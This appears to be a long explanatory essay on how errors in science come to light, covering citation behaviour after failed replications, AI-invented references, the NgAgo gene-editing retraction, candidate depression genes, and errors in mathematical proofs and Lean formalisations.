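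"Supporting" is an even more misleading label. Liu and colleagues count a citation as supporting if the earlier work provides evidence or methods that fit the new paper's claims, so the old paper supports the new one. If an article on open-plan offices cites the invented desk experiment as evidence, that citation counts as supporting, even though the article reports no test of its own.

Authors sometimes cite a finding to say that their own results support it. But when they call their results "consistent with" earlier work, the studies often used different measures and participants, and the authors may not have planned the comparison. If the results had disagreed, they could have blamed those differences or left out the older paper.

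Few citing papers report a real test. In the economics survey by Berry and colleagues, only 3.4% did, even under a broad definition.

### Citations after a failed replication

If authors kept track of tests of the findings they cite, a failed replication should reduce citations of the original paper or lead later authors to mention the failure. In most studies, neither happens often.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues followed 53 papers in the *American Economic Review* after the journal published 56 comments on them between 2010 and 2020. Most of the comments challenged the original, usually by reanalysing its data. After the comments appeared, the originals received an average of 74 citations a year, while the comments received seven. In 82% of cases, the original's yearly citations were higher after the comment than before it.

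Papers often gain citations as they age, so this increase doesn't prove that the comments had no effect. But citations to the 20 most cited originals followed a similar trend to those of other papers from the same issues. Citation growth slowed significantly for 23 of the 40 papers with enough data, although citations declined significantly for only five.

Economists neglected even the comments that Ankel-Peters and colleagues considered essential to cite, so they probably didn't neglect comments only because they had read them and decided that the originals had survived. The original authors were much less likely than their critics to think that later papers should cite the comment. When the original authors cited their own criticised paper in later work, they also cited the comment only 12% of the time.

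Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap didn't change significantly once the replication results were public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also examined about 2,000 later papers that cited a failed finding, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

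*nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, collects some of the criticism of the claim that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. The press release said these papers are cited "153 times more", but the real difference was 153 citations. Carol Ting objected to treating one replication with a p-value above 0.05 as proof that a finding is false. A reader suggested that replicators may have picked famous papers that already looked doubtful, which would create a link between citations and failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they used these three projects because the projects had objective selection rules.

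The link between high citation counts and failed replication may not hold more widely. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, by Lewandowsky and Oberauer, reports that citations don't predict whether a psychology finding will replicate. Even if papers that fail to replicate aren't cited more to begin with, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's other two results still suggest that most authors ignore failed replications.

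Other studies have mostly found small effects or none. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed papers that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) compared replicated economics papers with similar papers that nobody had replicated.

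The main exception is *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), which estimated that citations fell by 14% after a failed replication, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the drop grew over time. Its sample was larger than those of the earlier psychology studies, which might have missed an effect of this size. But the study compared each paper only with the trend expected for papers in the same sample, all of which failed to replicate, so psychologists may have been losing faith in these papers for other reasons, such as general criticism of older methods.

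| Study | Papers followed | Citations of the original after the test | How often later authors cite the test or mention the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 53, economics | no visible fall | comments get 14% as many citations as originals, on average |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80, several fields | no significant change in the gap | 12% |
| Schafmeister | 95, psychology | little evidence of change | not reported |
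| von Hippel | 98, psychology | 5–9% fall, not significant | under 3% |
| Coupé and Reed | 204, economics | no penalty for failing | not reported |
| Clark and colleagues | 228, psychology | 14% fall | not reported |

The newest evidence comes from FLoRA, the library of replication attempts. As of late 2026, FORRT reports no apparent association between the outcome of a replication and later citations of the original. Citations keep rising after both successes and failures. FORRT calls this a simplified preview of an ongoing study and warns against reading it as an effect of replication. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, May 2026) reports preliminary work on a stricter analysis comparing papers that failed to replicate with matched papers.

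A paper can still be cited often after a replication fails. Ellen Langer's well-known 1975 psychology paper "The Illusion of Control" argued that people overestimate their influence over chance events. In 2021, a replication with over 10,800 participants, 17 times as many as the original, failed to reproduce the result. According to the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, the replication had 42 citations after four years, while the original was still getting about 200 a year.

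Wikipedia articles also often cite a study without citing its replications. *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs*, a pilot analysis from May 2026, found 422 replicated studies that English Wikipedia cites. Only 13% of them were cited in an article that also cited a replication of the same study.

Some of these citations are reasonable. An author may cite a paper for its method or as part of the history of a topic, and a single failed replication doesn't prove a finding false. But someone who reads only the citing paper will usually not learn that anyone tested the finding, let alone that it failed to replicate.

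### Citations written by AI

Many researchers now use language models to find references and to write the sentences around them. Liu and colleagues tested how this might change what citations mean. They removed about 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers, then asked six models to write replacements. Each replacement had to name as many real papers as the original sentence had cited. The models had little more than the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side to work from.

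A separate model classified the citations by stance. It labelled 19% of those in the human sentences as contrasting, compared with 11 to 17% in the replacements. When the human author had contrasted or disputed earlier work, the models kept that stance in 35 to 51% of cases and turned the citation into a supporting one in 12 to 31%. They changed supporting citations to contrasting ones in 4 to 8% of cases. The models also chose papers that already had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones the human authors had chosen.

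Human annotators found the same shift in tone, so the classifier probably didn't create it. But the test may exaggerate the problem. The researchers who wrote the original papers knew which earlier work they disagreed with, while the models had to guess from a few lines of text, so a researcher who tells a model what to criticise may get very different results. Also, none of the six models was a leading one by the end of 2026.

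AI models also invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (October 2026) reports that all but one of the chat tools tested still returned invented citations.

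Some of these references end up in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the titles of 111 million references against large databases. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers treated the failure rate before late 2022 as normal and attributed the increase since then to AI. By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science working papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, four archives together gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

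In an audit published in *The Lancet*, researchers at Columbia University identified 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Practical Neurology reports that the share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

The two estimates differ more than they appear to. With about 50 references per paper, the figure from Zhao and colleagues implies about 14 invented references per 100 biomedical papers in August 2025. The *Lancet* audit found about 0.5 per 100 late that year. Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall excess of untraceable titles, which may include real works missing from the databases, whereas the Columbia team counted individual references it judged to be fake. The true number is uncertain, but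 both teams found a steep rise.

Experts on language models also publish papers with invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

Nobody can have read an invented source, so these counts give a minimum for unread citations in AI-assisted papers. There are probably many more, because a model can also suggest real papers that the author never opens. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. The real references also favoured prominent scientists, which would make sense if some of them also came from a model.

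Reviewers and editors seldom catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers with untraceable references from their first appearance online to journal publication, and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published version. Looking up a title takes a minute or two, much less than checking whether the source supports the claim.

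## When building on a finding tests it

Scientists often discover that a published result is wrong when they try to build on it and their own experiments fail. This can expose an error within months if hundreds of laboratories want to use the result and can easily tell whether it works. But most findings are rarely used this way, and researchers often don't report their failures. Some kinds of later work also seem to succeed even when the finding they build on is false, as happened for more than two decades in research on genes and depression.

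### Which uses depend on the finding

Most uses of a paper are not dependent uses, because their results wouldn't fail or change if the finding were false. Suppose the invented desk experiment was wrong, and tidying up doesn't make students work longer on an unsolvable puzzle.

| Kind of use | Example | What happens if tidying has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background citation | An article on offices mentions the experiment | Nothing |
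| Reuse of the method | A sleep researcher uses the puzzle to measure persistence after a bad night | The puzzle works as well as before |
| Reuse of the data | An economist uses the recorded times to see whether older students persist longer | The answer stays the same |
| Extension | A teacher tests whether a tidy classroom helps children concentrate | Either result is still possible |
| Dependent use | A psychologist has students tidy up to make them persistent, then tests whether they learn more words | The expected difference shouldn't appear |

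A project can depend on one claim in a paper and not on another. The economist's study doesn't test the claim about tidying, but it depends on the times being genuine, and an economist who looks closely at them might notice if someone had made them up.

Reusing code can spread an error instead of exposing it. If the psychologists' script scrambled the group labels, anyone who runs it on new data will scramble its labels too.

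### The argument that use is enough

Ioannidis (2012) describes, and then disputes, the traditional ideal that replication will sooner or later expose a wrong result. Building on a result can expose an error without anyone planning a replication. If one laboratory publishes a false result and another designs an experiment that depends on it, the second experiment should fail. Important findings attract the most users, so they get the most tests. These users want the finding to be true because their own projects rely on it, so nobody can easily accuse them of looking for a failure.

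Many senior scientists believe that building on a finding can test it. For *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 of the reviewing editors who advise the journal *Science* on submissions. An economist among them said that researchers who build on an important discovery find out whether it is sound. A geneticist said that people rarely replicate each other's work directly but often do experiments that would reveal a mistake in it.

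Peterson and Panofsky distinguish two motives for repeating an experiment. In a diagnostic replication, researchers want to know whether the original claim is true, so they copy the methods closely and accept whatever result they get. In an integrative replication, they want to use the finding, so they try to get it to work. If a chemical is out of stock, they substitute another, and if the result appears, they move on. The editors said they rarely did diagnostic replications. Integrative replications were common, but they weren't designed to test the original claim, so how much researchers learn about that claim from them depends on the field.

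Where laboratories share standard equipment and methods, a failed attempt to use a finding is strong evidence against it. A physicist who studies solid materials said that if one group can do something, another should manage it within six months, and that people discard results they can't reproduce. Another physicist said that Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated data in the early 2000s, had no chance of escaping "when the whole world is trying to reproduce you". Public data can have a similar effect in economics. According to one economist, researchers who download the same large datasets often repeat each other's calculations but don't write to say the numbers matched.

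A failure is much weaker evidence against a finding when experiments are hard to control. One neuropathologist called it naive to treat a failed replication as a refutation, because complex experiments can give completely different results in different laboratories for unknown reasons. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel (2023) similarly contrasts chemistry and physics, which correct themselves, with the social sciences, where failed findings keep their influence.

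The interviews record how scientists describe their work, which may differ from how they work in practice. The editors were also older and better funded than most researchers, and more likely to hear informally which results don't work.

### How often researchers build on findings

Studies that sort citations by purpose give a rough upper limit on published dependent use. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which 18.9% of references supplied something essential to the citing paper, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point, while 62.7% had no specific function. The share of dependent uses must be lower than 18.9%, because adopting a definition doesn't test a finding. At that rate, a paper with ten citations has at most about two dependent uses. The estimate leaves out failed attempts that were never published.

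*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent measure of reuse. It covers about 522,000 papers that cite foundation models, which are large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks, and uses the text around each citation to classify whether the researchers used the model or only mentioned it. Counting every citing paper as a user overstated adoption by 160% over five years, which means that only about 38% of the citing papers used a model. Of the citing papers from 2016 to 2024, 9.3% customised one, for example by training it further on their own data.

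The method misses papers that cite a model in passing and then use it without citing it again. But many of these models are free to download and designed for reuse, so the rate for ordinary findings is probably lower. Using a model also tests only some of the claims about it. A biologist who uses a model to count cells will notice if it confuses cells with dust, but not if its published accuracy was two percentage points too high.

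A clinical trial also tests the laboratory finding behind a treatment, because a treatment based on a false finding will probably fail. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 papers published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, each describing a promising new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the 101 technologies had reached a randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable result. Five were licensed, but doctors widely used only one of them. If a technology hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years, it seldom did so later.

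Newer figures are higher for trials but similar for approval. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined treatments already tested in animals. According to Science Media Centre Spain, it covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases, and 50% of the treatments went on to human studies, 40% to randomised trials and 5% to approval. Only 122 of 5,228 publications met its strict criteria, so these treatments may not be typical.

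A treatment can fail for reasons unrelated to the original finding, such as side effects or cost, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that most of the findings were false. But 74 of the 101 older findings were never tested in a randomised trial, even though they came from leading journals and suggested possible medical benefits.

Laboratory biologists may check each other's work more than these figures suggest. Biologists recently compared claims from 400 older articles on fruit fly immunity with the rest of the literature. Other publications had confirmed 61% of the claims, partly confirmed 7.5% and challenged 6.8%. Most of the remaining claims had no published follow-up. The low share of challenges is hard to interpret, because researchers who failed to confirm a claim had little reason to publish.

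### How many uses it takes to expose an error

A simple model shows how the number of uses affects the chance of catching an error. Suppose n later projects depend on a false finding, and each independently has a probability d of exposing the error and reporting it publicly. The probability that they all miss it is (1 − d)^n, so:

probability that the error surfaces = 1 − (1 − d)^n

The value of d is likely to be small, because the project has to fail visibly, the researchers have to blame the finding instead of their own work, and they have to tell people outside their laboratory. To use invented numbers, if the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 25%, d is only 5%.

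| Dependent uses (n) | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% | d = 5% on average, but no user can see half of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% | 20% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Use can't expose a false finding that nobody builds on, however obvious the error. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing the error (d = 5%), it takes 14 uses for the chance of exposure to pass 50%. If 18.9% of citations were dependent uses, a false finding in a paper with 100 citations would have about a 62% chance of exposure, compared with 10% for a paper with ten citations. The true share is lower, so these chances are also lower unless unpublished attempts make up the difference.

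The formula also assumes that users fail or succeed independently. In practice they often share methods, software and assumptions, and may all miss the same error. The last column of the table assumes that half of all errors are invisible to every user, and that each use has a 10% chance of exposing any of the others. A single use then still has a 5% chance on average. But 50 uses catch only half of the errors instead of 92%, and another thousand would hardly help. If b is the share of errors that no user can see, the formula becomes:

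probability that the error surfaces = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − d)^n)

This can't exceed 1 − b, however large n gets. The two versions give almost the same answer whether a finding has been used once or five times, so researchers can't tell from little-used findings whether their field has a shared blind spot.

Contact between laboratories that use a finding can also help expose it if it is false. A laboratory that fails alone has good reason to suspect its own technique, but it may start to doubt the finding after learning that dozens of others have failed too.

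### A gene-editing tool that nobody could use

In May 2016, Chunyu Han and colleagues at a Chinese university reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that a protein called NgAgo could edit genes in human cells. CRISPR, the standard tool, can only cut DNA next to certain short sequences, and NgAgo seemed to have no such limit. The paper reported success at all 47 places in the genome the team targeted.

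Biologists requested the NgAgo DNA sample nearly 400 times within months, according to *Google Forums Round Up* (Dewari, 2016), a guest post for Addgene, which distributes DNA samples to laboratories. Dewari had noticed people in online forums struggling with the tool and ran a survey. By 1 August, only one of the 88 respondents who had checked for disrupted genes had found any.

If NgAgo had worked in even a tenth of laboratories, a random sample of 88 would do that badly only about one time in a thousand. The respondents weren't a random sample, because people with problems are more likely to visit a help forum. Still, their results were far from success at 47 out of 47 sites.

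In November, 20 scientists published a letter about their failures, *Questions about NgAgo* (Burgess, Cheng and colleagues, 2016). It included data from eight laboratories that had repeated the key experiment with the same type of human cell and the same DNA targets and found no edits. Two weeks later, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, *Nature Biotechnology* published failed replications by three more groups and a formal expression of concern.

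Han had said that the experiments required "superb experimental skills", and later that contaminated cells could stop NgAgo from working. Burgess and colleagues replied that nothing in the published protocol seemed to need unusual skill, and that several of them had tested their cells for contamination first. Javidi-Parsijani, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *No evidence of genome editing activity from Natronobacterium gregoryi Argonaute*, ran NgAgo alongside a CRISPR protein. Only the CRISPR protein edited the cells' DNA, which made the skill explanation even less plausible. Khin, Lowe and colleagues (2017), in *No evidence for genome editing in mouse zygotes*, injected NgAgo into more than 100 fertilised mouse eggs, also without success.

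By early August 2017, 15 months after publication, Han's team had retracted the paper. The journal had found no obvious anomalies when it screened the paper, according to the South China Morning Post, so careful reading alone probably would not have caught the error.

A less thorough attempt to use NgAgo could have seemed to confirm that it edits genes. Burgess and colleagues reproduced one of the original results, in which NgAgo made cells produce less of a fluorescent protein, but when they sequenced the DNA, they couldn't show that editing was the cause. Xing, Ma and colleagues did find that NgAgo can cut DNA inside bacteria (*Prokaryotic Argonaute Protein from Natronobacterium gregoryi Requires RNAs To Activate*, 2022).

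Even in this case, most of the failures probably never reached a journal. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese scientists estimated that hundreds of laboratories had tried NgAgo and failed. The letter, the three reports in *Nature Biotechnology* and the two later papers represent about 25 research groups. If 200 groups tried the tool, about one in eight published its failure. At that rate, at least one published failure is practically certain when 200 groups try a tool that doesn't work, but the chance is only about 49% when five do.

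The rate is probably lower for ordinary findings, since a refutation of a famous paper is easier to publish. Refuting a paper also takes a lot of work. In an editorial quoted by The Scientist, the journal's editors wrote that it had taken "dozens of dedicated individuals" to produce well-documented refutations.

### Genes that were supposed to cause depression

Before scanning whole genomes became cheap, geneticists studying depression chose genes that seemed biologically relevant and looked for variants that were more common in depressed people. The most popular of these candidate genes affects how the brain handles serotonin, a chemical that many antidepressants act on. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with the illness. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with each other.

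In the early 2000s, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that a variant of the serotonin gene made stressful events more likely to lead to depression. Their paper had over 8,000 citations by 2018. Early attempts to replicate associations like this one gave inconsistent results, but many researchers responded by making the hypothesis more complicated. They tested the same variants with different kinds of stress, or looked for different variants in the same genes.

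In 2019, geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that the best-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with trauma or poverty. One variant passed a lenient statistical threshold, but its effect was so small that a study would need over 100,000 people to detect it reliably. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

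Supporters of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. But in these data, people who had experienced childhood trauma had about 66% higher odds of depression, so the questionnaires could detect a real influence. The geneticists also calculated that effects as large as those in the older studies would have shown up even if coin tosses had decided half the diagnoses.

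Hundreds of papers had built on the candidate genes without exposing the problem, mainly because a false association didn't make the next study fail. A research team could choose among several variants, types of stress and measures of depression. If it tried ten independent combinations, it had a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if no effect was real. It could then publish that result as an extension of the earlier work.

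A review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 shows the difference between extending a finding and testing it. Of the new findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with only 27% of the replication attempts. The failed attempts also had larger samples than the successful ones.

In the model's terms, n was in the hundreds but d was close to zero, because almost everyone had the same blind spot. The median study in that review had 345 participants, but reliably detecting even the strongest single variant in a later scan of the whole genome would take about 34,000. Another few hundred small studies would have added more false positives and contradictions. To settle the question, geneticists had to test the old claims on purpose, with samples hundreds of times larger.

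Some researchers still pursue these genes. In 2021, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* reported no interaction between the variants it tested and depression, but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, covers studies of whether such genes change the effect of exercise on depression, but warns that a large and reliable effect from a single common variant is statistically unlikely.

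### Why failed attempts go unreported

Researchers who can't get a finding to work often don't know whether to blame the finding or themselves. An immunologist told Peterson and Panofsky that a failure may just mean that the postdoc doing the experiment isn't good enough. A medical researcher who was beaten to every result by a famous rival recalled, "I thought I was incompetent", but the rival had been falsifying data.

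Not reporting a failure can also be reasonable. One endocrinologist said that about half of the findings their lab tries to build on don't work well enough to pursue, though the lab may try six or seven times if a finding would be especially useful. The endocrinologist guessed that only 10 to 20% of findings would still fail if the lab put all its effort into reproducing them. If that's right, 60 to 80% of the findings the lab drops are reproducible, and announcing every failure would cast doubt on a lot of sound work.

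Checking which findings are really wrong is slow and expensive. One immunologist said that obtaining and breeding the right mice can take up to a year before an experiment begins. A geneticist described a five-month project that cost $250,000 and doubted that anyone would pay to repeat it. Most laboratories would rather spend the money on something new.

Researchers may also be tempted to leave the work to others. In Dewari's survey, about two thirds of respondents planned to wait for others to get NgAgo working, and 10% intended to work on it themselves.

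Researchers who do publish a failed replication may gain little from it. One parasitologist doubted a paper that affected the laboratory's own research, and spent two years repeating the work and publishing the negative result. The journal neither retracted nor corrected the original. The parasitologist told Peterson and Panofsky that next time the lab would probably carry on with its own experiments instead.

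Several of the editors thought that science can manage without formal corrections because researchers hear which results don't work and stop citing them. This may be true in small fields where everyone knows everyone else. In psychology and economics, however, citations hardly fall even after a failed replication is published, so unpublished failures probably have even less effect. A newcomer with no contacts in the field can also easily spend a year on a result that several other laboratories have already given up on.

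## How errors in published proofs come to light

A proof should be easier to check than an experiment, because a competent reader can test every step without collecting new data. But few people read most proofs that closely, and errors have survived for years in papers that specialists studied and used. People usually find errors when they go through a proof line by line or prove something that contradicts it. A computer can do the line-by-line checking if someone first rewrites the proof in a formal language, and in 2026 AI systems became good enough to do much of the rewriting.

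### False theorems, broken proofs and gaps

Some errors in published proofs matter much more than others. The theorem may be false, or it may be true but not proved by the published argument. In the mildest cases, the argument has a gap that an expert can fill without changing the approach.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem is a famous flawed proof of a true theorem. Kempe argued that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The hardest step concerned a country whose five neighbours already used all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours in one part of the map and then two colours in another. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis point out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the proof stood for eleven years. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which either swap works alone, but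 doing both gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. From Kempe's argument, Heawood could prove only that five colours are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through the many cases.

During those eleven years, nobody could have discovered Kempe's mistake just by using the theorem. Four colours really are enough, so anything that followed from the theorem was true.

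People who use a false theorem may discover that it is false. If a paper contains a flawed proof that every number in a sequence is even, a later author may calculate the hundredth number and find that it is odd. But this requires someone to follow the theorem to a consequence they can check independently, which may never happen if the theorem has few users.

If two results contradict each other, at least one proof is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group found another proof of the American result.

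The size of a gap in a proof is also hard to judge until somebody fills it. *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) describes a mistake in an influential 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. Soon after publication, Andrei Suslin found the mistake in the proof of the first lemma, on which most of the paper's claims depended. The faulty passage was one paragraph long. Its replacement took 30 pages, didn't become public until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted.

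### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows what share of published proofs contain serious errors. In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of mathematicians' errors, with more than 130 pages of examples from antiquity to about 1900. It shows that excellent mathematicians make mistakes, but it lists only errors that somebody had noticed and includes no count of correct papers for comparison.

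The best available figure comes from reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley and an unusually careful reader. He wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes new papers for other mathematicians. Lamport (2022) went through them in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* and judged that 28 of the 84 papers (33%) contained a serious error. In 11 papers (13%), a result itself was incorrect.

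Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, told audiences for years that about a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and corrected this to "incorrect proofs or theorems". The distinction affects how errors come to light. Bergman reported a faulty proof but no false result in 17 of the 28 papers with errors (61%). In the model of dependent use, most of these errors would count towards b, the share of errors that no user can see.

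Using a false theorem doesn't always expose it either. Among the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed, eight had incorrect results. Two of the eight were wrong because they relied on results from two other papers in which Bergman had also found errors. The later authors had derived more false results without running into a contradiction.

Lamport warns against applying these figures to all of mathematics. The papers weren't a random sample, and all were in Bergman's area of expertise. Lamport also had to judge which mistakes were serious and which were typos. About 25 years later, he classified the first 51 reviews again and got the same total of 17 papers with errors, but only because he settled one borderline case to make the totals match.

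To estimate reliably how common errors are, experts would have to read a random sample of papers from many fields closely enough to find subtle mistakes. Counting published corrections is easier but misses most errors. The only other data Lamport found were in a 2013 paper on how often mathematics journals publish corrections, by Joseph Grcar, who noted that authors report few errors that way. Stoimenow (2022) describes cases in which people questioned the correctness of published mathematics, and partly blames a "complacent and idle attitude" in academia for how journals handle such cases. Ring theorists have a volunteer list, *Errata for ring theory literature*, but it depends on readers sending in the mistakes they happen to find.

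### Whether use and discussion make theorems reliable

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the best-known explanation of how mathematics stays reliable despite these errors. They argued that a written proof is only the start, and that a theorem becomes trustworthy through what other mathematicians do with it.

A mathematician who thinks they have a proof first explains it to colleagues. If the colleagues find it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft, which referees and then a wider audience read. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, and some find new proofs of the same theorem. Mathematicians have published over fifty proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law in number theory that Gauss proved in at least six ways. Others generalise the theorem, use it in larger proofs or connect it to another branch of mathematics. If all this goes well for long enough, mathematicians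 treat the theorem as established, even though nobody has written out every logical step.

The paper itself says that most theorems never go through this process. It quotes Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and says that most are ignored and only a tiny fraction are ever understood and believed by any sizeable group. The argument therefore gives good reason to trust famous theorems but little reason to trust an ordinary theorem in a journal.

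De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were mainly attacking attempts to prove computer programs correct. They thought nobody would ever read such long and tedious proofs, so the proofs could never earn trust the way ordinary mathematics does. Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on the letter, he credits their paper with some excellent observations but says it presented a false choice between ignoring verification completely and an unrealistic version of it that only naive supporters wanted.

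People don't have to read every formal proof if they have good reason to trust the program that checks the proofs. One program can check thousands of proofs, so it gets far more use and criticism than almost any single proof.

Errors can also persist in theorems that do receive attention. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Voevodsky found that an error in his own work had gone unnoticed through years of use and discussion.

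### Voevodsky's errors

In 1992 and 1993 Voevodsky wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers". It supported a new approach to motivic cohomology that he, Suslin and Eric Friedlander developed partly to avoid the gap in Bloch's paper. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong.

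Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999 or 2000, while lecturing on the subject. Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma was false as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker one that was enough for every application, and published the correction in 2006.

This case doesn't completely refute De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, because the applications were sound and the mathematicians who used the paper were right about the results that mattered to them. But because those results were right, using the paper didn't alert them to the error. Voevodsky concluded that a trusted author's technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it is difficult to check and looks like arguments known to be correct.

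Voevodsky's other error was the main theorem of a 1989 paper he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov about structures called ∞-groupoids. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper that implied the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so the mistake could have been in either paper. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

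Other researchers seem to have dealt with the conflict by avoiding the theorem, much as laboratories quietly drop experimental results they can't get to work. Voevodsky says that doubt led people to stop using the theorem, but that nobody challenged him about it, partly because of the authors' strong reputations. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list for Voevodsky now carries a warning that the main theorem is false and that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

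After these experiences, Voevodsky largely stopped his research on even more complicated mathematics. Errors in much simpler arguments had taken years to find, and he didn't know who would catch his mistakes in the harder work. He turned to univalent foundations, a new logical basis for mathematics that he designed to suit both human reasoning and computer checking. *Voevodsky's Unachieved Project* (2020) describes his wider goal as a computerised library of mathematics with automatic proof checking. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs.

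### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, usually with commands that each stand for many small steps. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, a few standard axioms and results it has already checked.

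A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are 2 × j and 2 × k, their sum is 2 × (j + k), which fits the definition. A proof assistant's kernel would accept this proof, but it would reject one that gave the sum as 2 × (j × k), regardless of the author's reputation.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a definition means what people think it means. Suppose someone typed a 3 instead of the 2 in the definition of "even". The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would still pass, because 3 × j + 3 × k = 3 × (j + k). Lean would have verified a true theorem about multiples of three, but the theorem's name would say it was about even numbers.

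Some wrong definitions prevent a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove or turn it into a different true statement.

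People can usually spot errors in a formal statement if it uses familiar concepts. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains over two million lines of carefully reviewed mathematics, and experts have vetted its definitions. Errors are harder to spot in newer subjects. A Xena post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

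Readers also need to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but someone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

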